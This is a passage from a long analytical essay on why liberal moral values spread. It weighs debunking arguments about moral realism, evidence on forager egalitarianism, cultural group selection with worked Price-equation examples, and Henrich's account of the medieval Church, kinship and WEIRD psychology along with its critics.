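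Hopster has a better explanation of why some people go further. People dislike inconsistency, so a dog owner who condemns dogfighting may have trouble defending factory farming when a vegetarian friend presses her on the difference. The philosopher Peter Singer's arguments for animal welfare work this way, and they appeal to people who feel no special warmth toward chickens. Hopster accepts, however, that consistency alone does not determine which way to resolve the conflict. The dog owner could decide that dogfighting is acceptable. If she gives up meat instead, she must already think that an animal's suffering matters, and a realist will ask where she got that idea. There is also little evidence, as the previous section described, that reasoning about like cases has changed many people's minds.

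Cofnas's doctoral thesis, *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs* (2020), considers the most demanding version of the idea, the principle that we have reason to promote the good of all sentient beings impartially. Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek argue that natural selection cannot explain belief in this principle, so the usual debunking arguments don't undermine it. Cofnas replies with a "how-possibly explanation", an account of how natural forces could have produced the belief. He concedes that all naturalistic explanations of morality are speculative in this way, but thinks a possible explanation is enough because it makes moral facts superfluous. But a debunker needs to show that the explanation is likely. Someone could invent a possible story in which people came to trust vaccines purely out of conformity, and it would give us no reason to doubt vaccines.

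### Is empathy a way of seeing?

Even if empathy drove much of the trend, it could still have led people to the truth. The philosopher Colin Marshall argues that feeling for a slave is a way of perceiving that slavery is wrong. Cofnas replies that natural selection explains empathy without appeal to moral truth. Animals that responded to distress helped their relatives, who shared their genes, and their partners, who might return the favour. He concludes that realists must show why an emotion that evolved this way would detect moral facts.

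Empathy tracks whether another creature is suffering, and a parent who misread a baby's cries would have raised fewer children. The dispute is about the step from "she is in pain" to "this is wrong". The Cornell realists count suffering as part of what injustice is, so for them empathy is one way people notice injustice. Huemer holds that moral facts cause nothing, so an emotion that responds to pain has no obvious connection with them. Cofnas's argument is therefore much stronger against Huemer's kind of realism than against the Cornell kind.

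Empathy is also partial. It is strongest toward family and friends, and fear can switch it off. This makes it a limited guide, but still a useful one. A person who pities her own child and ignores a stranger's is right about her child's pain but fails to notice that the stranger's child is suffering too.

Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, makes a similar point about self-interest. Thomas Hobbes and, more recently, David Gauthier held that moral rules are the rules that people have reason to accept for their own long-term benefit. If they are right, a process in which people pursue their interests and gradually settle on liberal rules tracks moral truth. Arvan agrees that Cofnas defeats Huemer's inference to non-natural facts, but thinks the same history supports this other kind of realism, because oppression provokes revolt and so even oppressors have reason to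 give it up in the long run. He admits that some slaveholders and tyrants may benefit over their whole lives, and that this raises the question of whether moral norms apply to everyone. The theory therefore leaves open whether a slaveholder who died rich and undisturbed had reason to free his slaves, which is far from the liberal belief that slavery is wrong.

### Were foragers equal?

Cofnas claims that certain liberal norms were universal among humans until people settled down and farmed. Anthropologists have become less willing to say this. *The Evolution of Equality* (2024) describes how earlier scholars listed features of modern foragers and projected them onto the distant past. According to *Fiercely Egalitarian* (Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues, 2025), Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki object that today's foragers often live on marginal land and deal with farming neighbours, so they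 may be poor models for people of the Ice Age. Singh and Glowacki think settled and stratified foragers existed long before farming. David Graeber and David Wengrow argue much the same, partly from archaeological evidence covering the last 20,000 years. That is only about a tenth of the period Cofnas describes, so the evidence cannot show what most of the period was like. Studies of living foragers cannot show this either.

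Thomson and colleagues analysed 666 observations of four African forager groups from a database of ethnographies. In three of the groups, people formed coalitions to hold down anyone who tried to dominate, as Boehm's theory predicts. The fourth, which invested more labour in future returns, used fewer such methods. The researchers chose African groups because they are among the most egalitarian known. Their earlier search across foragers worldwide had found more descriptions of hierarchy than of equality, though they warn that their search terms may have skewed the results.

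Equality in these societies also has limits. Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025), in *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, find that supposedly egalitarian societies are often unequal in seven respects, including leadership, gender and reproduction. They suggest calling a society egalitarian when its circumstances let most people secure their own resources, status and autonomy. Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues (2025), in *The 'I' in Egalitarianism*, tested whether the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, object to inequality itself. According to Eurasia Review's *Egalitarianism Among Hunter-Gatherers*, 117 Hadza adults privately divided food between themselves and an unnamed campmate. When they started with more banana chips than the other person, only 40.9% gave any away.

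This result supports Cofnas on motives. The Hadza share a lot in camp, where others can see the food and ask for it, and much less when nobody is watching, as we would expect if equality depends on people guarding their own share. But it also weakens his claim that the modern trend is a return to liberalism. Huemer's liberal values include recognising other people as moral equals. A person can refuse to take orders without believing that anyone else deserves the same freedom, so foragers may have had some liberal practices without the liberal belief.

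### Where Cofnas and Hopster disagree

Cofnas thinks the pressure toward liberalism comes from within every society, because every society contains a majority that would rather not be exploited. He objects that Hopster's view makes today's fairly liberal global culture to some extent an "accident." The word is a little unfair, since Hopster argues that industry and global trade favoured liberal norms. But Hopster's explanation leaves more room for a different outcome. If a different power had dominated world trade, conformity could have spread different values just as efficiently.

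They also draw different conclusions about moral realism. Cofnas says that convergence alone supports neither realism nor antirealism, because both can predict it, though he finds the naturalistic story more plausible. Hopster thinks the historical record favours antirealism, because historians can explain abolition in detail without mentioning moral facts, and adding them makes the explanation vaguer.

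Comparing societies that had little contact with each other would help to settle where the pressure comes from. Cofnas would expect their majorities to push in a liberal direction anyway, while Hopster would expect them to share a direction only if they faced similar conditions. The four African groups come closest to such a test because they probably have no recent common ancestry. Three of them suppressed would-be dominators in similar ways, but those three also lived similarly, sharing food soon after they obtained it instead of storing it, so the result fits Hopster's view too.

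## The case that values win by making groups succeed

Cofnas and Hopster explain why people might come to want liberal values and why countries in contact might come to share them, but neither explanation requires those values to make a society more successful. In the theory of cultural group selection, developed by Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, norms spread because they help the groups that hold them succeed.

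Darwin gave an early version of this idea in *The Descent of Man*, where he argued that a tribe whose members had plenty of "patriotism, fidelity, obedience, courage, and sympathy" would defeat most other tribes. Sympathy fits Huemer's liberal values, but obedience is closer to their opposite. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich mainly want to explain why humans cooperate with large numbers of non-relatives. Using their theory to explain the liberal trend also requires showing that liberal norms in particular help groups compete.

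### How groups stay different

Competition between groups can spread a norm only if the groups differ, and migration tends to make them alike. Suppose everyone in one village helps repair the irrigation canal and nobody in a second village of equal size does. If the villages exchange 5% of their people every year and the migrants keep their old habits, the gap in participation shrinks by a tenth each year. After 20 years it has fallen from 100 percentage points to about 12.

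Migration tends to make groups more alike genetically, but their habits can stay different because migrants can change theirs. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* describes a model in which migrants are disproportionately likely to adopt the majority's habits. If 70% of the people around a newcomer repair the canal, the chance that she will do so is higher than 70%. When this conformity is strong enough, societies stay different despite migration. The Swiss language border seems to be a real example. According to *How culture shapes choices related to fertility and mortality*, the people on its two sides are almost identical genetically and in constant contact, but cultural differences still affect their choices about health and children.

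Punishment also keeps groups different from one another. Suppose that repairing the canal takes a farmer three days of work a year and that the first village fines shirkers the equivalent of five days. Each farmer there is better off repairing, whatever he thinks of the rule. In the second village nobody repairs, and a farmer who tried alone would lose three days without saving the canal, so he is better off doing nothing. Both arrangements are stable equilibria, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to change.

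Punishment can enforce a useless rule as well as a useful one. In *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation*, Richerson, Baldini and colleagues discuss an experiment that Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues ran in 16 societies. Players could put money into a shared pot and then punish one another. Where they punished people who gave little, cooperation was high. In some societies they also punished people who gave a lot, and cooperation there was low. So punishment can explain why a group keeps its norms, but not why those norms are good for the group. Cultural group selection theory explains that by competition between groups.

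### How a successful group spreads its norms

The most obvious way for a group to spread its values is conquest. The Comanche took captives from other peoples, and within a generation or two the captives and their descendants had become Comanche. A group can also spread its values without fighting, by growing. Early farmers in several parts of the world had more food than the foragers around them and expanded into their territory, which is why some language families cover such large areas.

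Groups also lose members to better-run neighbours and copy those neighbours' norms, but norms are harder to copy than tools. An outsider can see how a neighbour's plough works, but he rarely sees all the rules that make a neighbour's courts work. He also can't try the rules out alone, because they have no effect until enough other people follow them. Richerson and colleagues give the same reason for the slow spread of good management between companies. Much of what makes a firm succeed lies in its employees' habits, so badly run firms often go out of business before they learn to imitate well-run ones.

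Richerson and colleagues' best evidence about liberal institutions concerns war. Democracies have been replacing autocracies for two hundred years, and they think this is partly because democracies are more likely to win wars. They rely on research by Dan Reiter and Allan Stam, who found that democratic leaders choose their wars better, perhaps because voters punish defeat. Soldiers from democracies also seemed to fight more effectively, even after Reiter and Stam allowed for wealth and other measures of power. Some of this success may only show that democracies avoid strong opponents, which would help them survive but wouldn't spread democracy to other countries. A victory spreads democracy only if the winner imposes its system on the loser, as the Allies did in Germany and Japan, or if other countries copy the winner.

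### The Price equation

A norm can be bad for the individuals who hold it and good for their group. The farmer who repairs the canal in a village without fines loses three days of work, while his idle neighbour gets the same water. Whether such a norm spreads depends on whether competition between groups outweighs the loss inside them. An equation named after George Price separates the two effects:

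Δp̄ = Cov(w, p) / w̄ + E(w × Δp) / w̄

Here p is the share of a group's members who hold the norm, and w is the factor by which the group grows. A bar means the average over all groups, weighted by their size at the start, and Δ means the change over the period. The first term, the covariance Cov(w, p), is the effect of competition between groups, and it is positive when groups with a larger share of holders tend to grow faster. The second term is the effect of changes inside groups. E also means an average over groups, here of the change in p within each group multiplied by w.

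A norm can become less common within each group and still spread overall if the groups where it is common grow faster. Suppose that two groups have 1,000 members each, and that 80% of the first and 20% of the second hold a norm that puts its holders at a disadvantage within their group. The overall share is 50%. The first group then grows to 1,300 people, while the second stays at 1,000. Because of the disadvantage, the norm's share falls by 2 percentage points in each group, to 78% and 18%. The first group now has 1,014 holders and the second 180, so 1,194 of the 2,300 people, or 51.9%, hold the norm.

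The equation gives the same result. The average growth factor is 1.15 and the covariance is 0.045, so the first term is 0.045 / 1.15, or about 0.039. The second term is −0.02. Together they raise the overall share by 0.019, from 0.50 to about 0.519.

If the two groups start out more alike, with shares of 55% and 45%, their growth factors are 1.175 and 1.125. The norm is as useful as before, since a share that is 10 points higher still adds 0.05 to a group's growth factor. But the covariance is now only 0.00125, and the first term is about 0.001. This is much smaller than the loss of 0.02 inside the groups, so the overall share falls to about 48.1%. With these numbers, the overall share would stay the same if the groups started at about 71% and 29%.

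If the first village's fines remove the 2-point loss, even the similar pair of groups moves in the norm's favour, though only from 50% to 50.1%. This is why Boyd and Richerson emphasise punishment and conformity. Group selection usually fails in biology because selfish individuals do better inside every group. Where a community punishes selfishness enough to remove that advantage, selection within groups no longer opposes competition between them, although that competition may still work very slowly.

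### How different are neighbouring groups?

Researchers measure how much groups differ in a trait with F_ST, or F for short, which is the fraction of the trait's total variation that lies between groups. F is 0 when a norm is equally common in every group, and 1 when each group's members either all hold it or all lack it. F is 0.36 in the first example above and 0.01 in the second.

Suppose that a norm costs each holder an amount c compared with other members of the same group, and that a group in which everyone holds it does better by G than a group in which nobody does. The gain from competition between groups is proportional to G × F, and the loss inside groups is proportional to c × (1 − F). The norm spreads if

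G / c > (1 − F) / F.

The benefit to the group has to be 99 times the cost to the individual when F is 0.01, 9 times when F is 0.1, and 4 times when F is 0.2.

*Culture rather than genes provides greater scope* (Bell, Richerson and McElreath, 2009) compares cultural and genetic differences between neighbouring groups, which are the groups most likely to compete. The cultural data come from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions, and the genetic data come from a study by Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues. F was about ten times higher for culture than for genes. If F were 0.005 for a gene and 0.05 for a norm, the gene's benefit to the group would have to be 199 times its harm to the individual for it to spread, while the norm's would have to be 19 times.

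Surveys of whole nations reveal little about tribes, the groups in which most human competition took place. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* comes closer, with estimates for 49 cultural traits in 759 people, including members of the Turkana, who herd livestock in northern Kenya. F ranged from 0.002 to 0.058 between clans of the same people or territorial sections of the Turkana, and from 0.087 to 0.215 between ethnolinguistic groups. By the formula above, a costly norm needs a benefit of roughly 4 to 10 times its cost to spread through competition between peoples, and at least 16 times, often far more, to spread through competition between clans. Turkana behavior fits this pattern. Richerson and colleagues describe cattle raids against other ethnic groups with an average of 315 men, most of them not close kin. Turkana warriors approve of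 these raids but strongly disapprove of raids on another section of their own people, even when their own section would share the cattle.

The differences are sometimes smaller. In World Values Survey data, only 1% or 2% of the variation in cultural norms is between ethnic groups within a country. At that level, a norm that requires individual sacrifice could spread through group competition only if it benefited the group 50 to 100 times as much as it harmed the individual. Competition between ethnic groups in modern states therefore probably has little effect on such norms.

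F also counts any difference between groups, whatever its cause, and better sampling would not fix this weakness. If people in one country are less tolerant because they are poorer, they may become more tolerant as they get richer, and the difference will disappear without any competition between groups. Cultural group selection needs differences that people inherit by learning from one another. Some evidence suggests that such differences are common. Richerson and colleagues report that Guglielmino and colleagues compared 47 customs in 277 African societies. In that study, family and kinship customs strongly followed a people's linguistic ancestry, while house types and the division of labour between the sexes often resembled those of unrelated neighbours. Customs about kin therefore seem to last long enough for selection to act on them.

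### Do gods who punish help societies grow?

Religion offers a test of the theory, because many religions ask people to be good to strangers. The psychologist Ara Norenzayan and his colleagues think belief in "Big Gods", powerful gods who care about morals, helped some societies to grow. People who believe a god is watching may behave honestly even when no one else can see them. Strangers who share the belief can then trust one another enough to trade and fight together. Their society grows, and the belief spreads with it. *Implicit and explicit influences of religious cognition on Dictator Game transfers* describes this model and its prediction that cultures with Big Gods cooperated more than cultures whose gods were weak or morally indifferent.

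If belief in Big Gods helped societies grow large, it should appear before or during that growth. In 2019 the anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the belief came afterwards, using Seshat, a databank of evidence about past societies. Other researchers then pointed out that the analysis had treated missing evidence about a society's gods as proof that it had no moralizing ones. This mistake tends to make the belief look more recent than it was, because small societies seldom left written records. The team retracted the paper in 2021.

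Whitehouse and colleagues later repeated the work with new measures and again found that moralizing religion did not drive the growth of complex societies. In a related analysis led by Peter Turchin, warfare appeared to be a cause of both. That would count against Norenzayan's hypothesis but not against cultural group selection, since warfare is one way groups compete. Missing records remain a problem, however, because nobody can recover the beliefs of most people who lived before writing. Even if Big Gods did help societies grow, the norms they supported were not always liberal. For example, a god who punishes theft among believers may also demand the punishment of unbelievers.

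### What the arithmetic leaves open

The Price equation holds for any population divided into groups, whether or not the groups compete. Suppose the first group in the example grew by 30% because it had a good harbour, and its people happened to hold the norm. The covariance would still be 0.045, and the norm's overall share would still rise to 51.9%. The equation shows that the norm spread along with the group's success, but not that the norm caused that success. The same doubt applies to the British navy's spread of abolition.

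Some critics go further and say that "group selection" only redescribes something simpler. Imagine two people who can each pay $1 to produce $3, which the pair splits equally. Anyone who pays gets $1.50 back, a gain of 50 cents, so self-interest is enough reason to pay. But if only one of them pays, she gains 50 cents while her partner gains $1.50. A group-level account, in which payers lose inside mixed pairs but pairs of payers beat other pairs, makes the same prediction as an individual-level account, in which paying is in everyone's interest. Richerson et al. (2003) use "group selection" for selection at any level above the individual, which includes competition between these pairs. Calling something group selection therefore explains little unless we also know which groups and which norm are involved and how the norm helped.

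Other theories explain cooperation without competition between groups. People help relatives, who share their genes, and they help those who will help them in return or who might hear about a refusal. People may also have evolved these habits in small bands and now apply them to strangers in cities, where the habits no longer benefit them. Richerson and colleagues accept that kinship and reciprocity matter, but doubt that they are enough to explain large-scale cooperation. A Turkana raider, for example, can't know the reputations of all 315 men beside him. But his own neighbours punish cowards, so he needs to worry only about what people at home will say. This weakens their argument, because reciprocity and punishment could explain why he fights.

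They can't so easily explain why the Turkana punish cowardice in raids on other peoples but condemn raids on one another, since the same kind of pressure could support the reverse. According to cultural group selection, peoples who weakened themselves by infighting lost to peoples who did not. This is reasonable, but chance or deliberate choice could also have produced the custom. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how many peoples had the opposite custom and what became of them.

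Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026), in *Cultural Evolution*, treat selection as only one of three forces that shape culture. Parents adapt what they teach their children to new conditions, people borrow from other groups, and selection spreads some traits because they help their holders survive and reproduce. Evidence from folklore, music and survey answers supports the theory's predictions about how far cultures have diverged. Those predictions do not cover which norms win, so the evidence does not separate selection from the other two forces.

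### Norms that the powerful impose

Cofnas objects that these models get the history of morals wrong. In the models, each person decides whom to copy, and punishment comes from individuals who have picked up the habit of punishing. Boyd and Richerson assume that for most of human history nobody formally enforced rules such as the ban on murder. Cofnas thinks foragers enforced them together and on purpose. In a sample of 50 foraging bands, Boehm found records of executions in 24, for offences including theft, refusing to share meat and breaking taboos. Individuals have little room to choose their norms in a group that kills or expels offenders.

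An incident among the Mbuti of central Africa shows how little choice people can have over their group's rules. Mbuti hunters set their nets in a semicircle, and each keeps what his own net catches. A man named Cephu secretly moved his net in front of the others and caught more. Back at camp, the others called him an animal and told him he could go and hunt somewhere else, which would have meant starvation. He wept, apologised and gave up his meat. He could not have defended himself by saying he preferred a neighbouring people's sharing rules.

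Gürerk and colleagues let players choose, in each of 30 rounds, between a group that could punish free riders and a group that could not. Most players first chose the group without punishment, where contributions soon collapsed, and almost all of them later moved to the other group. Henrich said this demonstrated cultural group selection, and he took the first choices as evidence that people cannot foresee which institutions will work. Cofnas replies that the players could not talk. Elinor Ostrom and colleagues had four groups of eight players manage a common resource. Halfway through, each group met for ten minutes and voted on whether to have penalties, and two groups adopted them. In two further experiments, players could talk before the first round, and both groups quickly agreed on a plan and a penalty. These are very few groups, and the players already had experience of similar games,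 so the results show only that people can sometimes see the benefit of a rule in advance.

Power can also spread beliefs that people would not have copied by choice. In 1492 Isabella and Ferdinand ordered the Jews of Spain to convert, leave or face execution. Cofnas reports that more than two-thirds of the Jews who had not already converted became Catholic, at least nominally. Most had no real choice, though a few may have converted because they admired the queen's piety.

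Copying often involves power. The Irakia Awa of New Guinea adopted the pig-raising practices of a more prosperous people, the Fore. The theory would count this as imitation of a successful group, but the senior men made the decision, and they had the authority to make it for the village. When some young men later wanted to give up pigs, the elders refused to discuss it. Other young people became Seventh-day Adventists, whose religion forbids pork, and gave up pigs without serious punishment.

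Cofnas has a good case against models in which norms pass only from person to person, but a weaker one against cultural group selection as a whole, because he mainly describes how a norm takes hold inside a group. Groups whose coalitions enforce useful rules can still outlast groups whose coalitions enforce foolish ones. A ruler who makes everyone in his territory follow the same rule even increases the differences between territories, which gives competition between groups more variation to act on.

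His objection is strongest where rulers choose norms for their own benefit. A rule of obedience may last because it keeps a king in power, even if it leaves the kingdom poorer and weaker than its neighbours. Someone who sees such a rule in many successful kingdoms could easily mistake it for a cause of their success. The same caution applies to liberal norms. Votes for women may have spread because women organised and won political power. In that case, countries would have adopted the change even if it made them no richer or stronger.

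### Slow selection and fast change

The theory's clearest estimate of how fast norms spread comes from Papua New Guinea, where Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson estimated how often groups died out or were absorbed by others. According to Richerson and colleagues, a norm that helped groups survive could spread to most groups in such a population in 500 to 1,000 years. They point out that this pace fits the gradual growth of societies over the last 10,000 years.

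The group-success explanation does not fit the last two centuries. Suppose that a norm takes 500 years to rise from 10% of people to 90%, and that the odds of holding it increase by the same proportion every year. After 50 years, 15% of people would hold it, or 12% if the whole rise takes 1,000 years. But the United States ended legal segregation in about a decade, and the latest wave of democracies in Huemer's count took about twenty years. Twenty years is less than a generation, so births and deaths could have caused very little of the change.

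The New Guinea estimate covers only the extinction and absorption of groups, and other kinds of competition are faster. A victorious army can change a country's laws in a year. Imitation can be almost as fast, and Boyd and Richerson have modelled how copying successful neighbours could spread a useful norm much more quickly than extinction does. So if group success explains the modern trend, it must have worked mostly through force and imitation.

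Imitation spreads the values that make groups succeed only if people can see which groups are succeeding and pick out the norms responsible. A poor country's government cannot easily tell whether the countries of Western Europe owe their wealth to elections, private property or their many engineers. The theory also implies that countries will copy illiberal states when those states are doing well. Some people did that in the 1930s, when the rich democracies were in a depression and Soviet industry was growing. A steady trend toward liberal values therefore requires either that liberal countries looked successful most of the time or that something other than success kept the trend going.

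Imitation also reduces the differences it depends on. As more countries adopt the same norms, the covariance in the Price equation shrinks, and competition has less effect on what people believe. Hanson thinks selection between cultures has already become weak.

Slow selection could still explain fast change if most of the selection happened earlier. A norm that took centuries to spread might have changed how people thought about relatives, strangers and authority, so that later generations quickly accepted liberal reforms. Henrich proposes such a history for Western Europe, beginning with the medieval Church's rules about whom people could marry.

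## The rise of WEIRD psychology as the main test case

Henrich's book *The WEIRDest People in the World* (2020) traces the history of WEIRD psychology. "WEIRD" stands for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic. People in WEIRD populations tend to be more individualistic than people elsewhere, more trusting of strangers, less inclined to conform and less loyal to their relatives. Henrich thinks Europeans acquired this psychology in the Middle Ages because the Western Church, which became the Roman Catholic Church, changed whom they could marry. He uses this psychology to explain why Western Europe grew rich and powerful.

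### From marriage rules to parliaments

In most farming societies, relatives organised daily life. A farmer's clan might own his land, his uncles might choose his wife, and his cousins might feed him when the harvest failed. He did well by obeying his elders, siding with his relatives and distrusting strangers. Marrying a cousin tightened the clan further. Henrich and his colleagues call this intensive kinship and think most of Europe lived in some version of it before the Church intervened.

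The Church's early marriage bans were narrow. In 305 the Synod of Elvira forbade a widower to marry his late wife's sister, and around 600 Pope Gregory I wrote against marriage between first cousins. Early in the second millennium the ban was extended to sixth cousins. If every couple had two children who survived and married, each person would have 4 first cousins and, if no branches of the family tree overlapped, 4,096 sixth cousins, so a strict reading of the ban would have left hardly anyone to marry in a village of 300 people.

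The Church also opposed polygamy, concubinage, remarriage and legal adoption, so a man without a legitimate son often had no way to get an heir, and many lineages died out. It wanted couples to choose each other and often expected them to set up their own household.

Henrich argues that people without clans needed help from non-relatives, so they joined guilds, chartered towns and universities. These groups needed rules that applied equally to all members, and they rewarded people who dealt fairly with strangers. Henrich thinks this made it easier to trade and exchange ideas with strangers, and eventually led to faster innovation and representative government. In *Cognitive bugs, alternative models, and new data* (2022), a reply to reviewers of his book, he adds that markets and voluntary associations, once established, weakened kinship further.

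The Scholar's Stage's *Historians, Fear Not the Psychologists* points out that the medievalist Michael Mitterauer traced Western individualism to changes in the medieval family before Henrich did, though other medievalists disputed his account. Henrich and his colleagues contributed a statistical test of the idea.

### What the 2019 study measured

That test appeared in *Science* in 2019 as *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation*. Schulz, Bahrami-Rad, Henrich and a colleague asked whether populations that spent longer under the medieval Church have weaker kinship ties and a more WEIRD psychology today.

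For each country, they separately counted the centuries before 1500 that its people's ancestors spent under the Western Church and under the Eastern Church, which became the Orthodox Church. If half of a country's people descend from a population with eight centuries of exposure and half from one with none, the country scores four. Within Europe, they divided the map into small cells and checked, for every half-century from 550 to 1500, whether a bishop had his seat within 100 kilometres, or two to three days' travel.

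They measured kinship in two ways. Their Kinship Intensity Index averages five features of a society: a preference for marrying cousins, marriage of one man to several women, extended families living together, descent traced through only one parent, and communities made up of kin or closed to outside spouses. The data come from the Ethnographic Atlas, which compiles anthropologists' observations of 1,291 societies, made around 1900 on average. The second measure is the rate of cousin marriage in the twentieth century. For regions of Italy, France and Spain, they estimated it from couples' requests for the pope's permission to marry a cousin.

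The 24 psychological measures include survey questions about trust and obedience, laboratory games, and observed behaviour. One counts the parking tickets that United Nations diplomats left unpaid in New York while they had immunity. In another, students rolled a die in private and received money according to the number they reported, so a country with many high reports probably has many liars.

### Countries, regions and immigrants' children

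Across countries, exposure to the Western Church and a scale combining 17 of the measures have a rank correlation of 0.63, where 1 would mean that the two rankings match exactly. After controlling for latitude, rugged terrain, farmland quality and distance to waterways, Schulz and colleagues found that five more centuries under the Western Church were associated with a 91% lower rate of cousin marriage. They were also associated with differences of 0.8 to 1.15 standard deviations in creativity, attachment to tradition, commitment to the existing social order, and trust in outsiders relative to insiders. These psychological effects sound huge partly because they are measured against the variation between national averages, which is much smaller than the variation between individuals. Countries also differ in wealth, courts and much else, and the team says that such comparisons can easily mislead.

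Their comparison within Europe is therefore more informative. It covers more than 200,000 survey respondents in 440 regions and compares people only with others in the same country. People from regions with a longer history under the Church reported more individualism, less conformity, and more trust in others and in their fairness. The pattern held when the researchers controlled for income, schooling, religion, Roman roads, medieval universities and monasteries, and population density in the year 500. It also held within the formerly socialist countries alone.

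But the effect is small. An extra thousand years under the Church was associated with a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation. The typical person in the region with longer exposure would be more trusting than about 54% of people in the other region, where 50% would mean no difference. Schulz and colleagues call this large because the Church had reached all of Europe by 1500. Today's gap doesn't show how large the gap was in 1500, but it is modest evidence for a theory meant to explain the industrial revolution.

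Differences in cousin marriage look more important in Italy. Where cousin marriage was most common, under 30% of households used cheques, and households kept about 40% of their financial wealth in cash. Where it was almost absent, more than 60% used cheques and kept less than 15% in cash. A province with twice the cousin-marriage rate of another collected about 8 fewer bags of donated blood per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 28. This relationship remained after the researchers allowed for the old borders of the kingdoms of Naples and Sicily, so it is not just a contrast between north and south. The evidence on individualism itself is weaker. Across regions of France, Italy, Spain and Turkey, eight of nine estimates had the expected sign, but none was statistically significant once regions were compared only within the same country.

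The third test compared more than 13,000 people born in Europe to immigrant mothers. A woman born in Belgium to a Moroccan mother and one born there to a Polish mother grew up under the same laws and in the same economy, so differences between them probably come from their families. People whose mothers came from countries with a longer history under the Western Church, or with weaker kinship, were more individualistic, more trusting and less conformist. A thousand years of exposure to the Church was associated with differences of 16% to 29% of a standard deviation in these traits. Kinship predicted similar differences among people whose mothers came from countries where the Church had little presence, though some of those estimates were too imprecise to be statistically significant.

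The Eastern Church never adopted the broad ban on cousin marriage and enforced its rules half-heartedly, so the theory predicts much weaker effects. Across countries, exposure to the Eastern Church is indeed almost unrelated to psychology. Among immigrants' children, though, a century under the Eastern Church predicted at least as much individualism and independence from authority as a century under the Western Church. Bad government or communist rule might have kept trust low in Eastern Europe itself, and people who grew up elsewhere would have escaped that. But if so, the broad ban on cousin marriage, the clearest difference between the two Churches, did not produce these traits.

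Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that, without a natural experiment, they cannot establish the causes beyond dispute. They do find that, in present-day populations, Church exposure is related to kinship and kinship is related to psychology. They have no psychological data from before the Church's rules, so the claim that trust in strangers rose in medieval Europe is inferred from who trusts strangers now.

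### The links nobody has tested well

The study doesn't test the steps that come after psychology, such as whether weaker kinship led to guilds or whether guilds led to parliaments. It only notes that other researchers have used these psychological differences to explain innovation, good institutions and prosperity. Henrich supports the steps from kinship to guilds to parliaments mostly with historical narrative. The order of events fits his account, since kinship weakened in at least some regions before Europe became richer than China and the Islamic world.

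*Islamic Law, Western European Law and the Roots of Middle East's Long Divergence* (2024) provides quantitative evidence on the later steps by comparing economic development in Latin Europe and the Middle East between 800 and 1600. European courts moved away from law based on family and clan in the late Middle Ages, and the study measures this change by the number of universities with law schools. For the Middle East, it uses the number of madrasas, the Islamic law schools. After 1200, growth sped up in Latin Europe, while places with more madrasas did worse. Henrich would expect this, but rich towns could also afford to found universities, so wealth may have produced some of the law schools. The study is about law, so it cannot show that a change in ordinary people's psychology came first.

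### Did the Church find the small family already there?

Several critics think the Church approved a change that was already under way or had happened long before. Passmore and Watts, in *WEIRD People and The Western Church*, suggest that the Church's marriage rules may have reflected changing attitudes, that the rules and family life may have reinforced each other, or that a third cause may have produced both. Today, kinship ties often weaken as people start to earn wages and move for work. Henrich answers that markets and cities cannot have started the process in Europe, which was then poorer and less urban than other parts of the world.

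Le Bris and Gay go further in *Distance to innovations, kinship intensity, and psychological traits*, arguing that Western Europe never had strong kinship to lose. They cite evidence that Roman families were nuclear and that, according to Augustine, people already frowned on cousin marriage by the fifth century. Schulz, however, had said in the Harvard Gazette (2019) that Europe's early kinship was not much different from the rest of the world's.

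The dispute about Rome is mainly about how to interpret tombstones. Two historians, Shaw and Saller, counted how often husbands and wives shared a family name and concluded that cousin marriage was rare. Henrich reworked their figures by removing the couples who probably shared a name by chance, then multiplying the rest by four, because only one of the four kinds of first cousin normally has the same family name. His estimates include 25% for Spain, 28.8% for northern Italy and 72% for Noricum, roughly modern Austria. He calls his assumptions conservative, but the results depend heavily on how many matches he treats as coincidences. If 5% of couples in a province share a name, the method gives a cousin-marriage rate of 18% when one match in ten is treated as a coincidence, and 2% when nine in ten are. Henrich used both rates of coincidence, depending on how common Shaw and Saller thought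 shared names were in each place.

Both sides also cite the same finding from ancient DNA, that women in early farming communities often moved away from their families to marry. Le Bris and Gay take this as evidence against cousin marriage. Henrich takes it, along with signs of male clans and polygyny, as evidence of intensive kinship. Both readings are reasonable, because a powerful clan can still bring in wives from outside. An index that averages five features hides the difference between strong clans and cousin marriage, and since its observations date from around 1900, it can't show when any of the features disappeared from Europe.

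Henrich's most original evidence is linguistic. Over the centuries, many European languages lost their separate words for different kinds of uncles and cousins. The "law" in the English term "sister-in-law" was the Church's canon law, which treated a wife's sister as a sister whom a man could not marry. German dialects other than Yiddish made the same change, and Yiddish speakers were not under the Church's rules. A general drift toward small families does not obviously explain why Yiddish was an exception. This is good evidence that the Church influenced how people thought about in-laws, though not that it broke up clans.

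Le Bris and Gay also tested a rival explanation, based on the anthropologist Emmanuel Todd's view that the nuclear family is the oldest human form and that complex families were invented later. In this account, complex families spread from a few centres, such as the Fertile Crescent and central China, and reached distant Western Europe weakly or not at all. Using the 2019 data, Le Bris and Gay found that distance from these centres predicts kinship intensity and cousin marriage better than Church exposure does. When they included both in the same analysis, only distance remained significant.

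The results for psychology were different. Among individual Europeans, Church exposure predicted the four psychological traits much better than distance did, while among immigrants' children distance did better. The European result is awkward for Henrich, largely regardless of Todd's theory. If Church exposure predicts how Europeans think but not how strong their kinship is, the Church may have influenced them by some route other than marriage, such as its teaching. Schulz and colleagues allow for other routes, but their explanation gives kinship the central role. Todd's theory also has a problem, since distance partly reflects how long ago people took up farming. When le Bris and Gay included the date of farming and compared countries on the same continent, the date usually explained kinship better than distance did.

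### Whether anyone obeyed

The historians Brian Connolly, Hans Hummer and Sara McDougall, writing for the American Historical Association (2020), raise a more basic objection, that no medieval Church had the power to impose such a change. Rules varied, and people routinely flouted them. The surviving records mainly describe royal and noble marriages, and close relatives in those families seem to have kept marrying each other. Parish priests probably could not have enforced a ban on marrying sixth cousins, since hardly anyone could have named theirs.

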